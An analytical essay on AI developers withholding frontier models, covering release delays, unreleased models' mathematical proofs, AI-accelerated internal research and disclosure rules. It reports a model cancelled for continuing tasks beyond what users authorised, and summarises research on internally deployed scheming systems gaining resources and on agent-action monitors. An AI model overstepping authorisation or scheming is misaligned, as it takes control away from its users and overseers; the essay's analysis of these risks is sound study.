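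The exact timing is harder to defend. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built. Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn explained that the company had become more confident in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic had given some notice in late May, when 9to5Mac (2026) quoted it as making swift progress on the safeguards. The June statement may have meant safeguards precise enough to stop attackers without hindering defenders, whereas Fable 5 uses a cruder method that blocks whole subjects. Penn admitted that it would block some harmless requests, although Anthropic found that at least 95 per cent of sessions never fell back on the older model.

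In late April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had also urged Anthropic not to widen access, for national security reasons.

Scarce computing capacity is another plausible explanation. Anthropic's chat service was available 98.73 per cent of the time in the 90 days to early April, or about 27 hours of downtime, and the company had just stopped subscribers from using their plans with some demanding outside programs. Chips that are running a large model for the public cannot be used for anything else. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes Microsoft as saying that its cloud business would have grown faster if it had received all the company's newest chips.

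If this explanation is right, Anthropic would withhold the model until more chips arrived or it became cheaper to run. Partners were to pay $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, five times the price of an Opus model. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this price could reflect the real cost of running the model on the hardware then available, and that the cost might fall to twice that of Opus by the end of 2026. By June, Anthropic was charging twice the Opus price for Fable 5. It may have found cheaper ways to run the model, or accepted a smaller profit.

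But a company whose only problem is a shortage of chips can raise its price until demand falls, and has no reason to block questions about hacking in particular. The shortage may well have affected how many partners Anthropic admitted in April, but it doesn't explain the restrictions on Fable 5 well.

The cynical explanation is that Anthropic withheld Mythos for publicity. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies write their release documents mainly to attract customers and investors, and recommends reading them as advertising. Claiming that a model is too dangerous to sell certainly attracts attention, and the US treasury secretary called in the heads of major banks to discuss Mythos. A publicity campaign should end soon, while people still want the product, and Anthropic began selling a version two months after the announcement, about a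 week after filing confidentially to list its shares. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson had some sympathy for the cynics, but he also found Fable so impressive that it made GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb".

AISI's tests show that the hacking ability was more than a marketing claim, but they don't explain why Anthropic withheld the model. A company can be worried about a model and also enjoy the attention. The timing doesn't help much either, because a release after nine weeks is compatible with safety concerns, a chip shortage or a wish for publicity. The restrictions that remained after the release are more informative, because neither a chip shortage nor a wish for publicity would give Anthropic much reason to sell a model that refuses some of its customers' harmless requests.

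Competition probably shortened the wait, whatever the motive. OpenAI had few close rivals when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2026 each week Anthropic waited gave customers more time to get used to GPT-5.5.

Competition strengthens one motive for restricting access to a model, which is to stop rivals from distilling it. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, argues that restricted access now partly serves to protect a company's lead. Fable 5 refuses prompts connected with distillation and is designed to give weaker help to people building advanced AI. Anthropic may have safety reasons for the second limit, since it also worries about AI speeding up AI research. Better filters might one day let Anthropic relax the rules on hacking, but it would still have little commercial reason to help its rivals.

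## Mathematical proofs from models that outsiders cannot use

Anthropic published test scores for Claude Mythos Preview and let the British government test it. For the unreleased mathematics models of 2025 and 2026, outsiders had little evidence besides the answers. A proof is unusually good evidence of a model's ability because people can check it without using the model or trusting the company that owns it, but it shows much less about how the model found it.

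### A gold medal and a wait of several months

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model attempted the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved five and scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). It had no tools and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students do. OpenAI published the solutions but relied on former medallists to mark them. The competition's own markers gave Google DeepMind's entry the same score, so OpenAI had little or no lead over its closest rival.

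OpenAI said it would not release the model or anything similar for several months, though one of its researchers thought a release by the end of the year was possible. In November DeepSeek published an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, and claimed gold-medal performance on the same problems. The solutions had been public for four months by then, and DeepSeek had built its model specifically for mathematics, whereas OpenAI's was a general model. GPT-5.4, which anyone could use by April 2026, scored 95 per cent on that year's American olympiad. The public therefore waited at most nine months for a comparable general model from OpenAI.

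The company kept testing unreleased models on research problems. In August 2026 it published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, and began releasing that model in September.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a case, in which a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

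OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for a hidden model. Training began on 28 August. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, so it tried the model on all those still open. About 10,000 agents, copies of the model working together, found the proof on 5 September. OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra only two days earlier, and it says the internal model was already "significantly more capable" than Astra.

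The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had actually solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Having good reason to think that a solution existed seems to have shortened the search for public-key cryptography. OpenAI's reason for starting its search was mistaken, but it still found a solution.

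The two men had been using OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether their private drafts had helped the company. OpenAI replied that nobody had looked at their data and that the two proofs differ. But it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models. Outsiders can't settle the question without the training data. The result would be less impressive if the model had learned part of the approach from experts, because it would have needed less ability to finish the proof.

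OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The check leaves little doubt that the theorem is true. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version does not match the written one. In one place, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five and uses a different argument.

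They also showed on a small scale how such a mismatch can arise. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked Astra for the same argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But the mismatch makes it harder to judge the hidden model. OpenAI wrote the Lean version with GPT-6 Astra, a model it was already releasing, so where the two proofs differ, the computer-checked steps may come from Astra, even though the main idea presumably came from the hidden model.

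Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the AI's proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Martin Hairer, said everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it did not name. They fall into 372 families of related results, since many are alternative proofs or consequences of the same discovery. The collection includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists this claim among results that mathematicians had not yet confirmed.

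About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version soon after publication, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The count in the title excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew after a day, when someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. An independent group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had advised OpenAI on how to publish the collection but did not endorse the results.

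On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's work on two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. For the third, OpenAI said the model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

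OpenAI held back the 1,147-page written proof of this last result while five outside physicists examined it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, and they published the code, which runs to about a million lines. The written proof remained private, and the committee did not claim to understand it fully. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the model did an enormous amount of expert work using a known approach, which is a different ability from finding a new one.

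### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题* (杨, 2026). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not expected the same methods to lead to a full proof.

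Alpöge published a full proof on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he had found it late the previous Sunday and, because Anthropic was about to list its shares, asked the company's chief executive when he could announce it. He waited until the day after the listing.

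He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, took a day to certify the proof, as described in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. This comparison was needed because code that compiles without errors could still prove a different theorem.

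Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument. The volunteers ran the checkers on a plain exported file so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Someone also rebuilt the whole project on an isolated computer and got an identical file of more than 61 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

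The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says his argument also proves a generalised version. No human yet understands the entire proof, and he admits that he doesn't either. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that in early December the Clay Institute still had not decided whether to award him the prize.

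Claude's share of the credit depends on Alpöge's account. He says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. His announcement did not name the version of Claude he used, but later reports describe it as internal.

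### What a proof reveals about the model

A verified proof sets a lower bound on the combined capability of the model, its computers and the people directing it. These varied a great deal from one result to the next.

| Result | Problems attempted | Computing | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, July 2025 | 6 | Two sessions of 4½ hours | None reported during the test |
| Ten results, August 2026 | No published figure | About $2,000 in all | People prepared the manuscripts with the model |
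| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | All 6 open Millennium problems and a few others | 130 billion tokens, "millions of dollars" | Researchers moved agents to the most promising problem and passed ideas between groups |
| Manuscripts, October 2026 | About 4,000 | On average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result | Little for most results |
| Riemann, November 2026 | No published figure | No published figure | A mathematician chose the approach |

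The August cost comes from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It is the price of the tokens needed to find the ten solutions, so it may leave out the cost of failed attempts.

Companies choose which successes to announce. The mathematician Terence Tao complains that they rarely disclose the approaches that failed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The number of problems attempted matters because a model with a chance *p* of solving each of *N* problems will solve at least one with probability

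1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

if the attempts are independent. With a one-in-ten chance on each of six Millennium problems, it would solve at least one 47 per cent of the time. Someone who heard only about the success might think it could solve such problems routinely.

A test whose problems are chosen by outsiders avoids much of this difficulty. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that specialists drew from their own research, and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI at first thought that at least six were probably right, then accepted that one of the six was wrong. The October release is harder to interpret. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9 per cent, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and one family may answer several questions. The real success rate could be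 higher, or lower if many of the unchecked proofs are wrong.

Spending more on computing has a similar effect to trying more problems. If a single attempt has a one-in-2,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and Lean can identify it. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so their attempts were not independent, but a large budget can still make up for a weaker model. With the same money and guidance, GPT-6 Astra might have solved Navier–Stokes too. To find out, OpenAI would have to give Astra and the internal model the same prompts, number of agents and time. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that no controlled comparison supports the claim that the internal model is significantly more capable.

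For this reason, the October manuscripts are probably better evidence about the model itself than the more famous Navier–Stokes proof. Nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance they contained.

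The lower bound may also be far too low. In September OpenAI said it had solved more than 100 open problems, but it did not reveal which ones until October. Companies can withhold their best results for longer. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so a proof is poor evidence of how well a model would run a business or plan a military campaign.

Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the advisory group in Princeton has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that scientists can't use. The group is worried about mathematics, where human understanding matters as much as the answer. But if the laboratories agreed, the public would lose some of its best evidence about their unreleased models.

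### Models that may never come out

OpenAI planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It cancelled the release in late September because the model had continued with tasks beyond what users had authorised. Xataka notes that OpenAI kept the model as a line of research. By 22 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancellation therefore seems to have delayed outsiders' access to a better model by weeks, though without scores for GPT-6.1 they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 is better at everything.

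Two days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on a wider debate. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future leading models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

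An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The company had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models exist.

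The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but Mills gives no measurements. "Far more powerful" could mean three months of progress or a year, which at the recent pace would be about 4 or 15 points on Epoch's index. People worried about a model are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Her main public examples of what the models can do are the mathematical results and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face. Both were already known, so they aren't independent evidence of how large the gap is. OpenAI's record of its training progress does show an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on one measure.

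The models behind the October manuscripts and the Riemann proof were still unreleased when Mills wrote. OpenAI had said it was working to release its mathematics model but had given no date.

One proposal in her report is for the companies to keep their best models and sell access to their abilities through products for science, mathematics and business. Customers would benefit from the models while knowing less about everything they can do. If a company kept training but released no new models, the hidden gap would widen until a competitor released something comparable, as OpenAI did within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos. If it also stopped training, the gap would close as competitors caught up.

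## Anthropic's models at work on Anthropic's research

The mathematical results of 2026 gave outsiders something to check. But when a company uses a similar model for its own research, it gets a better next model and doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders can't infer this from the prices of its current products. They see the result months later as a new model, and can't tell how much of the progress came from AI.

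### A loop behind closed doors

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a group that looks for signs of deception in AI systems, expect companies to release less as their systems improve, and think some systems might never be released. They use the term "internal deployment" only for systems that nobody outside the developer can use. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do part of their job is very valuable to the company that built it. The system helps to produce a better one, which does more of the job, and the company that was ahead gets further ahead. Selling the system would give competitors the same help, so the company has a reason to keep it to itself.

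They were worried about two outcomes that outsiders might not notice. First, a company might unknowingly do its research with a scheming system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could gain access to more and more of the company's resources, and internal systems may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions on sale. Second, everything might work as planned, and a few people might gain enormous power before any government realises it.

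In 2025 this was mostly a forecast. The report acknowledged that very little was known about how companies used their systems internally, and it relied heavily on executives' predictions. Companies have not stopped selling their models since then, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released several in 2026, presumably because sales help pay for chips. The prediction that they would use AI on their own research has held up much better.

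### Who writes the code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. The figure includes only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, whereas its executives' estimates of 90 per cent or more include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure probably understates Claude's share slightly, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

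The share of code doesn't show how much faster the work goes. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes had been possible before but took little effort only once Claude could make them, so AI can create slack as well as use it up.

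Anthropic also runs tests that are closer to research. It gives each new model code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't mean that real training runs would get 52 times faster.

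In another experiment, a team of Claude agents tried to find out whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

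Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, the best model of the previous November, was 51 per cent. But at 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model with this record could be very useful to a researcher who is stuck, but it would often make a good researcher's decisions worse.

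### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September Anthropic published a new measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no human takes part. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

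Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives 1 per cent in March, which would make the rise faster. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The models might give Claude too much credit or misjudge work that people discussed in person. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend, but a new model might rate the same work differently from an old one, which could distort the trend. Even perfect ratings would show only who did the work. If Claude leads a task but takes as long as a person would have, the share of work led by Claude rises but research gets no faster.

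About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checked their actions in advance and blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. This somewhat eases Apollo's worry that companies would leave internal systems unsupervised, but the number of blocks doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

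OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, saying it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. It is hard to say which company is ahead, because OpenAI describes the length of the tasks and Anthropic describes the share of the work its models do.

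### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In March, the median estimate from 130 people on Anthropic's research teams was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated around 12 times as much in informal polls, The Indian Express reports.

Even if they were right, the company would not be developing models 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

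overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Speeding up half of the work 12 times makes the whole only 1.85 times faster. To double the overall pace, AI would have to speed up about 55 per cent of the work 12 times. The work that AI doesn't speed up soon becomes the bottleneck. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. Experiments also need time on chips, and setting them up faster doesn't shorten that time.

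The answers themselves are unreliable. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and thought that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR criticised Anthropic for neglecting the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. Amdahl's law supports that criticism, since a company can double its pace while people still do nearly half of the original work by hand.

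### A speed-up that public models barely showed

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private text. The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to a doubling.

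Outsiders had other reasons to doubt that anything dramatic was happening. In September Ramez Naam, whose graph Marcus had cited against the alarm over Mythos, asked where the intelligence explosion was. He saw no clear progress by OpenAI's models on tests drawn from the company's real research tasks. If he was right, AI could be writing most of the code at these companies without becoming much better at research.

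Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to the main figure, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

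METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought AI might account for 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The pace had risen by 90 per cent, so AI alone would have brought it to roughly 1.7 times the old pace. On those figures, Anthropic's public statement in August could still have been true in October. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

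Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training one of these in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. METR's report referred to them only by codenames.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. The internal scores make that argument hard to defend. A release delay can therefore mislead outsiders about the recent trend as well as the current level, and in this case it misled some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial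 one. But readers could have known part of this, because Anthropic had publicly reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

A developer also gets more out of a model than its customers do, even after releasing it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users. He doesn't mean this as a measurement, but almost no customer could afford to run 30,000 agents around the clock.

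### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The index mainly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at these than at anything else. Epoch AI gives the same caution about the industry's faster progress since 2024. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so it would be wrong to credit Claude with all of the year's acceleration.

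Readers can't check most of the rest. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR accepts donations but takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though the companies give it free use of their models. That makes its judgement more credible than Anthropic's own would be, but METR admits that much of what it saw could be interpreted in several ways.

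Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing material was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. If so, at least some of it probably describes private slack, because competitors could speed up their own research just by reading it. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, which would have wanted to keep such methods to itself anyway.

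### What a faster pace does to the hidden gap

When AI speeds up its developer's research, the hidden gap widens even if the release delay stays the same. At the recent public pace of 15 ECI points a year, an eight-month delay hides 10 points. If internal use makes research 1.5 times as fast, the private pace rises to 22.5 points a year and the same delay hides 15 points.

| Speed of research | Points a year | Gap after 4 months' delay | Gap after 8 months' delay |
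|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.5 times | 22.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 1.9 times, METR's main figure | 28.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 3 times, near METR's upper limit | 45 | 15 | 30 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, because they apply a ratio from Anthropic's index to a pace that Epoch AI measured across the industry. That pace may already reflect some help from AI.

Suppose research speeds up by 1.5 times at a company that releases every model after an eight-month delay. For the next eight months, outsiders see only models finished before the speed-up, which improve at 15 points a year. The company's unreleased models meanwhile improve at 22.5 points a year, so the gap between the two grows from 10 points to 15. After that, the released models also improve at the faster rate. They don't jump suddenly unless the company also shortens its delay, but anyone who planned for the old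 pace has lost eight months of preparation.

The same arithmetic limits Apollo's claim that the leader pulls ahead. Suppose a competitor is three months behind and both companies are gaining 15 points a year. A new model then doubles the leader's pace. Three months later the competitor has an equally good model, and its pace doubles too. By then it is 7.5 points behind instead of 3.75, but still only three months behind. To lengthen its lead in months as well, the leader would need another advantage, such as more chips or a method the competitor didn't have.

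A company a year behind the leader can rent a better model than its own to use for research, so it depends on what the leader sells. If the leader stopped releasing models, or made them less helpful with AI research as Anthropic has with Fable 5, the trailing company would fall further behind.

Whether progress can keep accelerating by itself depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each point of progress speeds up research enough to bring *r* further points. One point that people achieve without help then leads eventually to

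1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) points,

provided *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if it is 0.9, the total is 10. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Cunningham and others (2026) judged the feedback in AI research too weak to sustain itself. METR's result doesn't contradict them, since in this simple model an *r* of about 0.5 is enough to double the pace.

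But *r* should rise as models take over more of the work, and fall if good ideas become harder to find or chips run short. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. Anthropic's people are still involved, which probably keeps *r* well below 1 for now.

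### Who outside can see in

Some officials are entitled to information that competitors and investors are not. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law.

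SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes it available to others. Stix and colleagues had read more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws and found that in most of them "deploy" could be interpreted to include internal use. SB 53 defines the word more narrowly but covers internal use separately, through the confidential summaries.

The summaries may still contain little about the pace of research. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Doubling the speed of research is not in itself one of these ways. A company could reasonably judge the risk from its current model to be low, as Anthropic and METR both did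 for the July models, and leave out of its summary how soon it expected a much better one.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring the relevant disclosure. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including how they have used the model to develop or test other models. But the report is due when the model goes on the European market. The preamble to the AI Act, the law behind the code, also exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service it provides to others. Lawyers could dispute whether developing a future product counts as essential. Until that is settled, a model that never goes on sale may never need a report.

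The most detailed access is voluntary. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give them access to systems and data comparable to its own staff's. METR's investigation began well before this promise and is separate from it, according to McCandlish, but it suggests what terms evaluators might get. METR could say whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether its conclusions depended on the cut material, but it could not publish that material. In a few cases Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even to METR.

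This arrangement lets a few people outside the company see a speed-up that customers and competitors can't measure. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence without giving it to other AI companies, if Congress kept the report confidential.

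## Prediction markets on AI releases: what happens when insiders trade

An AI company's staff see much more of what happens inside it than evaluators and officials can, and prediction markets let staff profit from that knowledge. People trade contracts on these markets that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents means traders think the event is about 30 per cent likely. Two of the best-known markets are Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain under accounts that don't show their owners' names.

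If someone who knows that a model is coming buys contracts on its release, the price rises and everyone else can infer that a release is more likely. Some supporters of these markets defend insider trading for this reason, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information.

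One Polymarket contract asked whether Google would release its Gemini 3.0 model on 17 November 2025. Struct, a website that tracks such contracts, counted 448 traders and about $497,000 of trading. Another contract paid out if a Gemini 3 model scored at least 1,500 by the end of the year on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. These markets were small compared with trading on the timing of Anthropic's share listing, which reached $6 million according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026).

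### Well-timed bets on OpenAI

In early 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. This is the best-established case at an AI company, but the contract, stake and profit are unknown. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original Wired report, says OpenAI did not name the person or give details of the trades.

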